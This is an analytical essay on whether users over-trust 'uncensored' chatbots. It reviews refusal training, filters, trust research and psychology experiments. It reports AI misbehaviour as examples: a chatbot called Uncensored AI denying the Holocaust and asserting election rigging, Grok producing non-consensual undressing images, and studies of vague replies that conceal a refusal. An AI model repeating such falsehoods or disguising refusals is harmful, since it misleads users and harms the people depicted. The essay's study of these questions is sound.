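# Do users over-trust uncensored AI models as more honest than filtered ones?

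## What an uncensored model is and how over-trust is measured

An uncensored model is a language model that someone has altered, built or advertised to answer requests that other models decline. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to produce more text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. "Uncensored" refers to a model's willingness to answer, but sellers and enthusiasts often suggest that such a model also tells truths the others hide. Users who believe this may trust its answers more than they merit. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models that appeared on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, between January 2024 and March 2026.

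### How a chatbot comes to decline a request

After its initial training, a language model simply continues text, and developers add the refusals. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, list where developers can intervene: the training data, the training of the model, the provider's written instructions that precede a conversation, and guardrails, which are separate programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs.

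A model never learns material that is left out of its training data. The Beijing company Moonshot used this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data but kept general coding skills, and the model then scored 81.0% on an internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the curbs. Removing such a model's refusals later does not restore the missing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download, run and modify) with filtered training data also resisted later attempts to train the unwanted abilities in, and that the filtering did not reduce their general performance. Gaps can also appear without any decision by the developer. Noels and colleagues cite a finding that even Western models avoid topics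 banned in China when the user writes in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not when the user writes in Traditional Chinese. Presumably censors had already removed material from much of the mainland text.

After a model's initial training, developers teach it to refuse certain requests by rewarding some kinds of reply and penalising others, but the model still has the knowledge it withholds. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the company's older method, which trained models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the prompt. In its example, a user asks for technical details of igniting fireworks, which might be for a holiday display or for a bomb. OpenAI's o3, trained with the older method, treated the question as innocent and answered in full. GPT-5 declined to give the specifics, explained why and pointed to manuals and safety standards.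 Its training rewards helpfulness and penalises replies that break OpenAI's safety policies, with larger penalties for worse breaches, so it focuses more on what the reply contains than on what the user seems to intend.

Some filters are separate from the model and do not change it. Google's *Safety and content filters* says the filters around its Gemini models act as a barrier and do not directly influence the model's behaviour. When a filter blocks a reply, it removes the reply's content and gives the model no feedback. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that grade both the user's prompt and the model's reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Such filters are part of the service, so a person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home avoids them without altering the model. Filtering also varies by application. For Gemini 2.5 Flash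 and later models, Google leaves the adjustable filters off unless a developer turns them on, while the filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data always run.

The layers are hard for users to tell apart. Noels and colleagues sort refusals into error messages, canned replies that recur word for word, and refusals that the model composes itself. They take the first two as signs of an outside check and the last as a sign of training. All three are hard censorship, meaning open refusal on a topic. Soft censorship leaves out facts or views without saying so, as when an account of Joseph Stalin omits the accusations of genocide. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale of willingness to answer that runs from a flat refusal, through a refusal with reasons and an offer of a safer related topic, to partial compliance and then full compliance. A partially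 compliant reply sounds cooperative but is deliberately vague and contains no statement of refusal, so a user could easily mistake the vagueness for ignorance.

### What people mean by "uncensored"

The word "uncensored" covers products with rather different histories. A refusal-removed model is a copy of an open-weight model that someone changed after its release so that it seldom declines requests. Further training or direct editing of the model can reduce refusals. 10a Labs reserves the term "uncensoring" for such changes, which target the refusals trained into a model, not outside filters. Companies both sell these models and give them away. Venice.ai, for example, offers explicitly uncensored models at tiered prices alongside mainstream ones.

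A permissive chatbot, such as Grok, is one that its provider markets as having few or no restrictions. The provider may have trained it that way from the start rather than removing restrictions later, or may only claim that it has few. Users cannot tell from the advertising how much filtering it has.

Other developers retrain models only to undo state censorship. Noels and colleagues note that Chinese rules require generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". A developer elsewhere can take a Chinese open-weight model and train it to answer questions on the political subjects its maker suppressed. The retrained model may still refuse to help with weapons. It is "uncensored" on a definite list of subjects, and people can look up what the original model left out about them. An American model with its refusals removed might have no such list and just be generally willing to comply.

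### Honesty, accuracy and willingness

These definitions do not cover whether the answers are correct. Accuracy is the share of a source's answers that are correct. Honesty is saying what one believes and not hiding it, so an honest speaker can still be wrong.

Honesty, accuracy and willingness to answer are separate qualities, as three people at the scene of a road accident can illustrate. A witness says what she believes but gets the car's colour and speed wrong, and she openly tells a reporter that she won't discuss the driver, who is her nephew. She is honest, but neither accurate nor willing. A spokesman for the haulage firm takes only two questions and answers both correctly, but deliberately implies that the lorry was sound when he knows it failed its last brake inspection. He is accurate, but neither honest nor willing. A third man talks to any reporter and makes up whatever he didn't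 see, so he is willing, but neither honest nor accurate. A model that hallucinates, meaning it presents a false or unsupported statement as fact, outwardly resembles the third man, though it is disputed whether a model holds anything to be true, and so whether it can be honest in the full sense.

Trust researchers drew much the same distinction long before chatbots. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance (what it does and how reliably), which includes competence; process (how it works), which includes openness and integrity; and purpose (why it was built), which includes a source's motive to lie. In these terms, the word "uncensored" is relevant to openness and motive but gives no information about competence. But Lee and See observe that people infer one ground from another, and may judge how well a machine performs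 from what they believe about how it works. They add that reputation and gossip shape trust before a person has any direct experience of the machine. Users might therefore naturally conclude that a model with nothing to hide is probably right. This is an inference from a general account of trust, however, and the review contains no evidence about chatbots.

### Trust, reliance and over-trust

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust guides reliance, which is a behaviour, but doesn't determine it, because intentions and then practical constraints such as workload and lack of time also affect what a person does. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied too much on their automated navigation system. They failed to step in after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted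 off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Appropriate reliance requires trust that matches what the machine can do, and overtrust is trust that exceeds it.

Lee and See also want trust to be specific, attached to particular functions rather than the whole system. This matters for uncensored models because a user who finds one frank about politics, and therefore trusts it about drug doses, is extending trust to a subject where the model hasn't earned it.

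Later work made the idea testable case by case. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who receive advice from an AI. In this literature, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also treat over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling, and they include handing over decisions that people ought to keep. Over-trust, then, is trusting or relying on a source more than its accuracy warrants, and it shows most directly when people accept wrong answers.

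How much people say they trust a model predicts their behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation. Distrust did sometimes change what people did; one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or effort, whatever they think of it. A survey in which users call uncensored models more honest would therefore be evidence about trust, but fairly weak evidence that those users act on wrong answers.

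Counting how often people agree with a model can overstate their reliance on it, because they may have already held the same view. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a measure that counts only cases where either the person's first judgement or the AI's advice was correct, but not both. Someone who starts out right and switches to the AI's wrong answer has over-relied. The measure excludes people who gave the same wrong answer as the AI from the start, because their agreement doesn't show whether they relied on it. Researchers need a first judgement to tell these cases apart, which is why 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide once on their own and again after seeing the advice.

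### The label effect

The label effect is the change in trust or reliance that comes from what people hear about a model while its answers stay the same. To measure it for over-trust, an experimenter would give two randomly chosen groups identical answers, tell one group that they come from a "filtered" model and the other that they come from an "uncensored" one, and compare:

label effect on over-trust = (share of wrong answers accepted under "uncensored") − (share of wrong answers accepted under "filtered")

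Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 70 of 100 answers are right and 30 are wrong.

| | Label "filtered" | Label "uncensored" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 15 | 21 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 50% | 70% |

A correct decision is either accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, so the "filtered" group makes 60 + 15 = 75 of them and the "uncensored" group 66 + 9 = 75. The "uncensored" group accepted six more right answers and six more wrong ones. These cancel out in the total, which therefore does not show the label's effect. The label effect on over-trust is 70% − 50%, or 20 percentage points. The label does not explain the other 50%, because people accepted half the wrong answers even from a model they believed to be filtered.

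*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues for separating how often a person follows the AI from how well the person can tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested whether explanations improve people's use of AI advice, illustrates why. Explanations improved it overall. They raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the rate at which people properly overrode wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. The push towards following the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the better overall score did not show that people had become better at spotting errors. A flattering label could work in the same way, and with a fairly accurate model it would even look beneficial. The harm also depends on the stakes. If accepting a wrong drug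 dose is worse than rejecting a right one, the "uncensored" group in the table is worse off despite having the same total of 75.

Subtraction partly solves the problem of prior agreement, because random assignment puts about as many people with the same mistaken belief in each group. But the formula needs questions with settled answers, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's replies can be partly correct or concern matters where nobody has an answer key. Those matters include contested political and moral questions, where the promise of an uncensored model probably appeals most. Because both groups see identical answers, neither meets more refusals than the other, so the formula also leaves out whatever users conclude from seeing one model decline and another comply. Outside the laboratory, the models' answers do differ. If uncensored models really were more accurate, it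 would be sensible to trust them more, and a positive label effect would only show people applying a reasonable habit in an artificial setting where it doesn't work.

No published experiment seems to have changed only the label "uncensored" while keeping the answers the same. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from related questions, which leaves room for three views. Some hold that uncensored models deserve extra trust because filtering makes models withhold or distort the truth. Others hold that this trust is misplaced, because users mistake willingness to answer for honesty and then accept wrong answers they would otherwise have questioned. A third group thinks the label makes little difference, because people judge by the answers they get and by what they already think of AI.

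## The view that unfiltered models tell more of the truth

The best-known statement of the view that uncensored models deserve extra trust came in April 2023, when Elon Musk told Fox News that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be politically correct and to say "untruthful things". This accusation went further than a complaint about refusals, since a model that declines to answer doesn't tell the user anything false. According to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, Musk planned a rival called TruthGPT, a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe", which became the basis of his company xAI's chatbot, Grok.

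When Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, Musk called it "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, although the company was pitching it mainly for coding and office work. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had acquired xAI that February. Its filing to go public repeatedly described xAI's mission as developing "truth-seeking artificial intelligence", according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

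Smaller sellers make the claim more bluntly. Unbottled.ai offers 128 models, 15 of them uncensored, and its front page, *Uncensored AI Chat* (2026), promises "the actual answer, not the approved version". The slogan implies that other providers' models have the true answer but give a different one. Unbottled.ai gives no accuracy figures with the promise, and it sells mainstream models under the same slogan.

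Such slogans appeal to a distrust that predates chatbots. A commenter on the essay *Public facing censorship is safety theater* wrote that "tens (hundreds?) of millions" of centrist, conservative and libertarian people don't trust large technology companies to censor fairly, because they think the companies favour the left. The number is a guess, but someone with that distrust will naturally take "uncensored" as a sign of a model's political leaning, and therefore of whether to believe it.

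President Donald Trump applied a related idea to government purchasing in July 2025 with an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. As an example of the problem, he cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their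 purchasing procedures. The order does not restrict what companies sell to the public.

Trump's order reflects a suspicion of developers like Musk's, but it doesn't require uncensored models. A heavily filtered model could meet the truth-seeking principle if the answers it did give were accurate and properly hedged, while an uncensored model that made things up would not.

### The argument, step by step

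Slogans leave out most of the reasoning, but it isn't hard to reconstruct:

1. Filters stop a model from giving some true answers.
2. The companies and governments that set the filters have interests of their own, and these affect what they filter.
3. A model without the filters therefore has less reason to mislead.
4. So its answers deserve more belief.

Filters do withhold some truths. A provider that blocks a working bomb recipe, for example, is deliberately keeping accurate information from the user. But most people who object to filtering are concerned about other truths, such as awkward facts about politics, crime or medicine. A model's refusal to explain bomb-making is very weak evidence of whether it also withholds those facts.

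The people who set filters clearly have interests too, and people on both sides say so. In *Uncensored Models* (2023), the essay that introduced many hobbyists to the idea, the engineer Eric Hartford observed that training a model to show restraint gives its publisher "political, legal, and PR protection". Governments have stronger interests and more power to enforce them, and state-censored models are the clearest examples of models that give outright false answers. But sellers of uncensored models also have interests. If a company's customers already suspect that the mainstream is lying to them, the company has a commercial reason to offer answers that confirm their suspicion.

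The claim that an unfiltered model has "less reason to mislead" follows only loosely from this. A model probably has no reasons of its own, so the claim is best read as saying that fewer people have shaped this model's answers to suit themselves. Removing refusals does undo one kind of shaping, but it leaves whatever slant the model picked up from its original training data and may add a new one. Hartford made his models by retraining on examples from which he had removed refusals and what he judged to be "biased answers". By the definition used here, selecting training data this way can itself be filtering, even though he did it to make the models answer more.

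A better argument for this view than any the sellers make is that filtering makes a model's silence less informative. Suppose a user asks a filtered model whether a drug company hid a medicine's side effects, and the bland reply mentions no cover-up. The user can't tell whether there was nothing to mention or the developer trained the model to avoid accusing companies, so the reply is weak evidence that the company is innocent. Silence from a model that really has no such training is stronger evidence, because it means either that there was nothing to find or that the model didn't know of it. Once a user catches a filtered model leaving something out, its reassuring answers on related subjects also become weaker evidence. This seems to me a sound reason to want less filtering, or at least filtering that users are told about.

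It still doesn't deliver the conclusion. To get from "less reason to mislead" to "deserves more belief", the argument needs a further premise about accuracy: that when nobody has bent the model's answers, they are right at least nearly as often as the filtered model's are. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let *d* be the share of a model's answers that filtering makes false, and *a* the share of its other answers that are right. Then

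accuracy = (1 − *d*) × *a*

In another invented example, a filtered model gives false answers because of its filters 5% of the time and is right in 80% of the rest, for an accuracy of 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. An uncensored model has no such distortion, but the process of altering it has made it somewhat less competent, and it is right 75% of the time. The filtered model is slightly more accurate, even though it is the only one altered for political reasons. On a subject that a government censors heavily, where filtering makes 40% of the answers false, the filtered model's accuracy drops to 0.60 × 0.80, or 48%, well below the uncensored model's 75%. So the argument can be right about a censored subject and wrong about most of what people ask a chatbot, such as how to treat a burn or fill in a tax return.

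Refusals don't enter into *d*, because a refusal is not a false answer. "Tells more of the truth" can mean either that a model states more truths in total or that a larger proportion of its answers are true. A model that answers everything will probably state more truths in total than one that declines a third of the time, but it may also state more falsehoods. A user deciding whether to believe a particular answer needs to know the proportion.

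Mainstream chatbots provide a rough illustration of what can happen when models decline fewer questions. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests them with questions on news topics. In 2024 most of the chatbots declined many such questions; a year later they answered every one. Over the same period, the share of responses containing false information rose from 18% to 35%, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). If the chatbots had declined 30 of every 100 questions in 2024, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would have given 18 false answers and 52 sound ones. In 2025 they gave 35 false and 65 sound. Sound answers would therefore have increased by 13 and false ones by 17, and the sound share of the answers given would have fallen from 74% to 65%.

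The comparison is rough because the chatbots had also gained web search in the meantime, and it didn't test removing refusals from a finished model. The differences between chatbots in 2025 are more informative. All of them were equally willing to answer by then, but Inflection's produced false claims 57% of the time, more than three times the 17% rate for Google's Gemini.

### Truth, freedom, privacy and adult content

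Many people who want uncensored models never argue that they are more truthful. Hartford's essay is the best example, because later enthusiasts treat it as a founding text and it contains no claim that uncensored models are more accurate. He gives four other reasons for making them. American popular culture is not the only culture, so "every demographic and interest group deserves their model". Trained restraint interferes with legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it, erotic roleplay or satisfying curiosity. People should control what runs on their own machines: "It's *my* computer, it should do what I want." And developers who want to add their own values need to start from a model without someone else's.

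Hartford's appeal to pluralism is hard to reconcile with the view that unfiltered models are more truthful. He wants Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each to have their own model. If two of those models give conflicting answers on a matter of fact, at least one is wrong, yet on his account its owner has just as much right to it. He comes closest to a claim about truth when he complains that models trained on ChatGPT's output inherit its political bias, but even there his remedy is choice. He also concedes that public chatbots should resist controversial and dangerous questions, which some of his successors would not.

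The essay found supporters with money. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave Hartford a grant to continue his work, with no stake in return, as 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reported. He also asked GPT-4 to write a reply to his essay and published it. In Hartford, in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*,

 the reply had a courteous but unmoved reader: he saw validity on both sides and pronounced his own argument stronger "and, of course, correct".

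Sellers tend to mix claims about truthfulness with claims about privacy and refusals. Unbottled.ai promises "the actual answer" on the same page as "No refusals" and "No one reads your chats". Venice.ai has likewise advertised privacy and the absence of censorship together. Each of these may be worth paying for, but a private conversation is no more likely to be accurate than a public one. A customer who has confirmed that a service keeps no records still doesn't know whether its answers on vaccines are accurate.

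SpaceX's share filing separates candour from accuracy more than Musk's advertising does. The company described some of Grok's modes as designed for "more candid, direct, or less reserved" output, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. It also warned investors that the "Spicy" mode carried heightened risks, including "misinformation or deceptive outputs", according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Lawyers write such warnings to cover anything that might go wrong, so this one is not an admission that Grok is inaccurate, but it does show that the company's own lawyers thought a mode could be both candid and misleading. *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that xAI, in a lawsuit against a user it accused of making child sexual abuse material, called Grok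 a "neutral tool, subject to user control", which is different from a tool that seeks the truth whether the user likes it or not.

Sexual images show most clearly that looser filtering is different from truthfulness. In December 2025, Grok began producing pictures of real people with their clothes digitally removed or replaced. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*, argue that talk of "free speech" obscured the question of who was responsible for the harm. Whether or not the free-speech defence is sound, it has nothing to do with truth. A picture that digitally undresses a real woman is false, and looser filtering produced more such pictures.

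Sometimes an appeal to freedom is offered in place of evidence. Worldcrunch reports that when a user on X challenged Grok over a claim about the Nazi gas chambers, the chatbot replied that the US Constitution protects freedom of expression and allows critical examination of historical narratives. The Constitution also protects false statements about the gas chambers, so citing it doesn't help someone who wants to know what happened in them.

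Complaints from Grok users give some idea of what they mean by censorship. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, told Gizmodo that it had 873 complaints mentioning Grok and released 153 of them. Novak (2026), in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, reports that many are about trouble cancelling a subscription, while others object to limits on use or to moderation. Some complaints about accuracy came from people who had asked Grok whether someone contacting them was a scammer. Grok was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the wrong answers could be financially disastrous. These users acted on what the chatbot told them, but nothing suggests they did so because they thought it was uncensored.

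None of the first four complaints that Novak prints accuses Grok of hiding a fact about the world. A subscriber in Minnesota found that video prompts that had worked for weeks no longer did. A Texan wanted explicit deepfakes. A writer in New Jersey said the safety features had "crossed into censorship territory" because Grok would not write a kidnapping scene and responded with a lecture about morality. A user in South Carolina complained that a feature for customising Grok doesn't work, mainly on the evidence that "Grok itself admitted" as much. That user took a chatbot's account of its own settings as a confession. The account may have been correct, but a model can hallucinate about itself as easily as about anything else.

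An earlier batch of about 200 complaints about AI companies included one about truth. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* quotes a person who accused Grok of spreading a blood libel (the old slander that Jews use human blood in their rituals) about a video of a rabbi blessing people with wine. This person was complaining that Grok had said something false, not that it had withheld something true. Neither FedScoop nor Gizmodo could verify the complaints, and people write to a consumer agency chiefly when they have lost money. Users who came to Grok for the truth and feel they got it would have no reason to write. The letters are poor evidence of how many people believe Grok is honest, but they show that paying customers can care a great deal about censorship for reasons unrelated to facts.

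### A chatbot that promised unfiltered information

Uncensored AI, which two entrepreneurs founded in Omaha, Nebraska, in 2023, openly claims that its product tells more of the truth, promising to "provide unfiltered information and tackle controversial topics head-on". In *Uncensored AI*, Thomas and Schumann (2026) tested the product for the broadcaster Euronews on false stories that circulate in Europe.

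Asked whether the "Great Replacement" was real in the European Union, the chatbot called it a "documented policy". This conspiracy theory claims that elites are deliberately replacing Europe's population with immigrants. When asked about the Holocaust, the chatbot said it was a lie and that the Nazis had only meant to deport the Jews. Asked whether the EU manipulates elections in its member states, it replied that the EU "rigged them with surgical precision". All three answers are false. The company did not respond to Euronews's request for comment.

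The answer about elections included the claim that the reader hadn't heard it before because most journalists were "either bribed or brainwashed". This is the argument from interests again, now used to support a falsehood. Anyone who relies only on the idea that powerful people suppress the truth can't tell a suppressed fact from an invented one, since neither appears in the newspapers.

Thomas and Schumann give no error rate, so their test can't show how Uncensored AI compares with ChatGPT overall. They report that the chatbot sometimes gave a more nuanced and thoughtful reply when they repeated a question, which counts against the idea that filters hide a model's "actual answer". If the same model denies something once and discusses it sensibly another time, a user who asked only once has no reason to think that the blunter reply was the one the filters would have hidden.

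Some people have used the chatbot's answers to persuade others. NewsGuard found that influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X had shared screenshots of them, including a claim that Israeli agents killed the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk. The authorities have charged a 22-year-old man from Utah with the killing.

The screenshots suggest that the influencers expected people to take a chatbot's word seriously. We can't tell from NewsGuard's count of followers how many believed the chatbot, or whether the word "uncensored" helped persuade them.

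Someone who holds this view might object to using NewsGuard as a judge of accuracy. The Free Beacon, a conservative news site, asked a chatbot connected with NewsGuard about sex and gender and found the answers one-sided, with moderate and conservative sources missing. It argued that fact-checkers' biases could end up in supposedly neutral technology. The worry is fair for disputes over gender, where answers depend heavily on the choice of sources. But it doesn't make the answers Euronews received more credible, because Thomas and Schumann ran those tests themselves and the evidence for the Holocaust doesn't depend on NewsGuard's ratings.

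A stronger defence is that Uncensored AI may not be unfiltered at all. A chatbot that calls its doubters "sheep" and swears at them may well be following instructions to talk like a conspiracy theorist. In that case, its makers have steered it at least as hard as OpenAI steers ChatGPT, and its behaviour would not count against unfiltered models. But if this defence is right, users cannot rely on the label "uncensored" to identify those models.

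## The view that users mistake bluntness for honesty

A label can change what people believe even if it describes a model poorly. According to the second view, users see a chatbot answer everything firmly and without apology, and take this as a sign that its answers are true. Support for this view comes mainly from psychology research on how people react to refusals, why confident answers convince them, why they want to hear forbidden messages, and when they admire speakers who break social norms. None of the experiments tested the label "uncensored", and the work on forbidden messages and norm-breaking concerned human speakers, so applying it to chatbots takes some inference.

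### How people react to refusals

Zheng and colleagues tested people's reactions to each step on their scale of willingness to answer, from flat refusal to full compliance. Each of the 480 participants put two questions to each of four chatbots, making 3,840 evaluations in all. The chatbots together covered offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. The researchers assigned participants a motive for every question, so someone asking for classic jokes might play a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or a person looking for jokes to offend people with. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance.

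Participants preferred full compliance to every kind of refusal, and their ratings hardly changed even when they were playing someone with a harmful purpose. Among the refusals, they most liked partial compliance, a deliberately vague reply that never admits to refusing. It lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did, including ratings of transparency, meaning how open the chatbot was about its decision. Participants therefore considered a chatbot more open when it hid its refusal than when it flatly declined. A low transparency rating for a flat refusal is understandable because it gives no reasons, but it does tell the user truthfully what the chatbot is doing, which the vague reply conceals. People who judge openness this way would probably also think well of a model that never refuses, whether or not its answers were true.

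That last step is a guess, because the researchers asked participants about satisfaction, helpfulness and frustration, but not whether they believed the answers. The participants were also role-playing, so they lost nothing when a chatbot refused a request.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, did ask about accuracy. They showed 599 Americans a system's replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. About as many replies were false as true. For one group the system always answered, and for the others it refused two or four of the questions. On a five-point scale, participants were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, which scored about 1.2 when they came without an explanation. Participants rated the false answers 0.82 of a point less accurate than the true ones on average, so they had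 not simply believed them but preferred a doubtful answer to none. Nahar and colleagues warn that training models on users' ratings may therefore teach the models to guess.

Doubting an answer doesn't always stop people from using it. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study of a simulated persona that made up answers to unanswerable questions 52% of the time. Users accepted the wrong answer in more than half of those cases.

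The groups whose system refused did not rate its other answers as less accurate. Overall ratings of the system, which combined 13 items including "trustworthy" and "believable", did not differ measurably between the groups. Participants also did not take refusals as a sign of care and give more credit to the remaining answers. They seem to have been annoyed only by the refusals themselves, which counts against the claim that each refusal makes a filtered model less credible.

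The one exception was participants with a strong need for closure, who dislike uncertainty and want definite answers. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 of a point higher than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, rating the true ones only 0.72 of a point more accurate, compared with 0.93 among people with a weak need for closure. This difference was much the same whether or not the system refused, so refusals did not cause it. Nobody has shown that people who want definite answers are the ones who seek out uncensored models, but if they are, those models will attract users who are somewhat less likely to notice their mistakes.

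The result also has little bearing on political censorship. Refusals in the experiment either gave no reason or cited missing or conflicting information, and the researchers excluded polarizing subjects such as politics and religion. Users have reason to suspect a cover-up if they think a chatbot's maker has forbidden an answer, but not if they think the chatbot lacks the information. Each participant also saw only one system, whereas sellers of uncensored models invite customers to compare a chatbot that declines a question with one that answers it. That comparison might well affect trust even if refusals alone do not.

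### Why confident answers convince people

How a model words its answers has a better-documented effect on belief. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 people read a language model's answer with its explanation and estimate the probability that the answer was right. In one experiment, the models wrote each explanation in nine versions, combining three degrees of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest versions gave only the answer and the degree of confidence.

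Participants rated answers as more likely to be correct when the model expressed more confidence, which is reasonable if that confidence tracks accuracy. They also gave higher ratings to answers with longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured how often a person rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare versions, which is effectively no difference. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so the models contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that their ordinary explanations did not convey.

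On the multiple-choice questions, participants then gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. This was reasonable, since few of them knew the subjects. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all much weaker than current ones, but readers probably still mistake length for knowledge.

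*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment on how people use such answers. Its 404 participants answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw replies from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these groups saw the replies unchanged. For the other two, half the replies began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but..."). The fourth group had no AI.

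| What participants saw | Answered correctly where the AI was right | Answered wrongly where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| AI with no expressions of doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| AI with impersonal doubt in half its replies | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt in half its replies | 90.2% | 52.2% |

On the questions the AI got wrong, participants answered incorrectly 35.3% of the time even without AI. That rose to 67.0%, an increase of 31.7 percentage points, with an AI that never expressed doubt. With an AI that expressed doubt in the first person, the increase was 16.9 points, a little over half as large. The researchers had not planned this breakdown before they collected the data, but their planned analysis found a difference in the same direction. Participants gave the same answer as the AI 80.9% of the time when it never expressed doubt and 74.8%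 of the time when it expressed first-person doubt.

The researchers assigned these expressions of doubt at random, so they were unrelated to which answers were doubtful. They helped because they made people more careful, and several participants wrote that they had searched the web when the AI seemed unsure. Almost any extra care helps when an AI is wrong half the time, but when it is right 95% of the time, random warnings could easily do more harm than good by making people doubt correct answers.

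Participants rated the system about equally trustworthy whether or not it expressed doubt in the first person (3.86 with doubt and 3.90 without, out of 5), although they acted differently in the two conditions. They were less willing to use it again when it expressed doubt (2.91, compared with 3.25). One complained that the system was "very non-committal" and so hard to trust. That distrust was warranted because the system made errors, but a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to remove the doubt instead of the errors. A few participants suspected that the AI was hedging to avoid liability or because of a rule against giving medical advice. Someone who thinks this way could easily mistake a useful warning for censorship and prefer a model that doesn't give one.

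Since these experiments used language models, their findings apply directly to uncensored ones if those models do sound surer or say more. But a confident tone isn't unique to uncensored models. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) concludes that language models in general systematically fail to convey their uncertainty and that people may over-rely on wrong answers as a result. If removing refusals also removes some of a model's remaining expressions of doubt, its users will probably accept more of its errors. The cause would be the wording of the answers rather than the "uncensored" label, so this would happen even to people who had never heard the model called uncensored.

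### The appeal of forbidden messages

If the label itself has an effect, it is more likely to come from the idea that someone has tried to suppress the answers. Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975), in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, tested how this idea affects people who never hear the suppressed message. They told 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina to expect a taped speech arguing either that police should never be allowed on university campuses, which most students disagreed with, or that mixed dormitories were good for university life, which most agreed with. The experimenter then said he could not play the tape because a group had objected. For some students this was the YM-YWCA, a Christian youth organisation they liked, and for others the John Birch Society, a far-right group they disliked. Half the students also heard that the group had just spent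 two years studying the subject, which made it seem more expert. Afterwards a second experimenter, who claimed to be running an unrelated survey, asked for their opinions.

Censorship made the students more eager to hear the speech in seven of the eight combinations, and in those seven their opinions moved towards it. On a 21-point scale where higher numbers meant more disagreement, students who still expected to hear the speech about police averaged 16.4. Three of the four groups who believed it had been censored averaged between 11.0 and 12.4, at least four points closer to the speech's position, although they had not heard it. The fourth group, whose censor was both liked and expert, wanted to hear the speech less than before and averaged 17.5, about the same as students who knew of no censorship.

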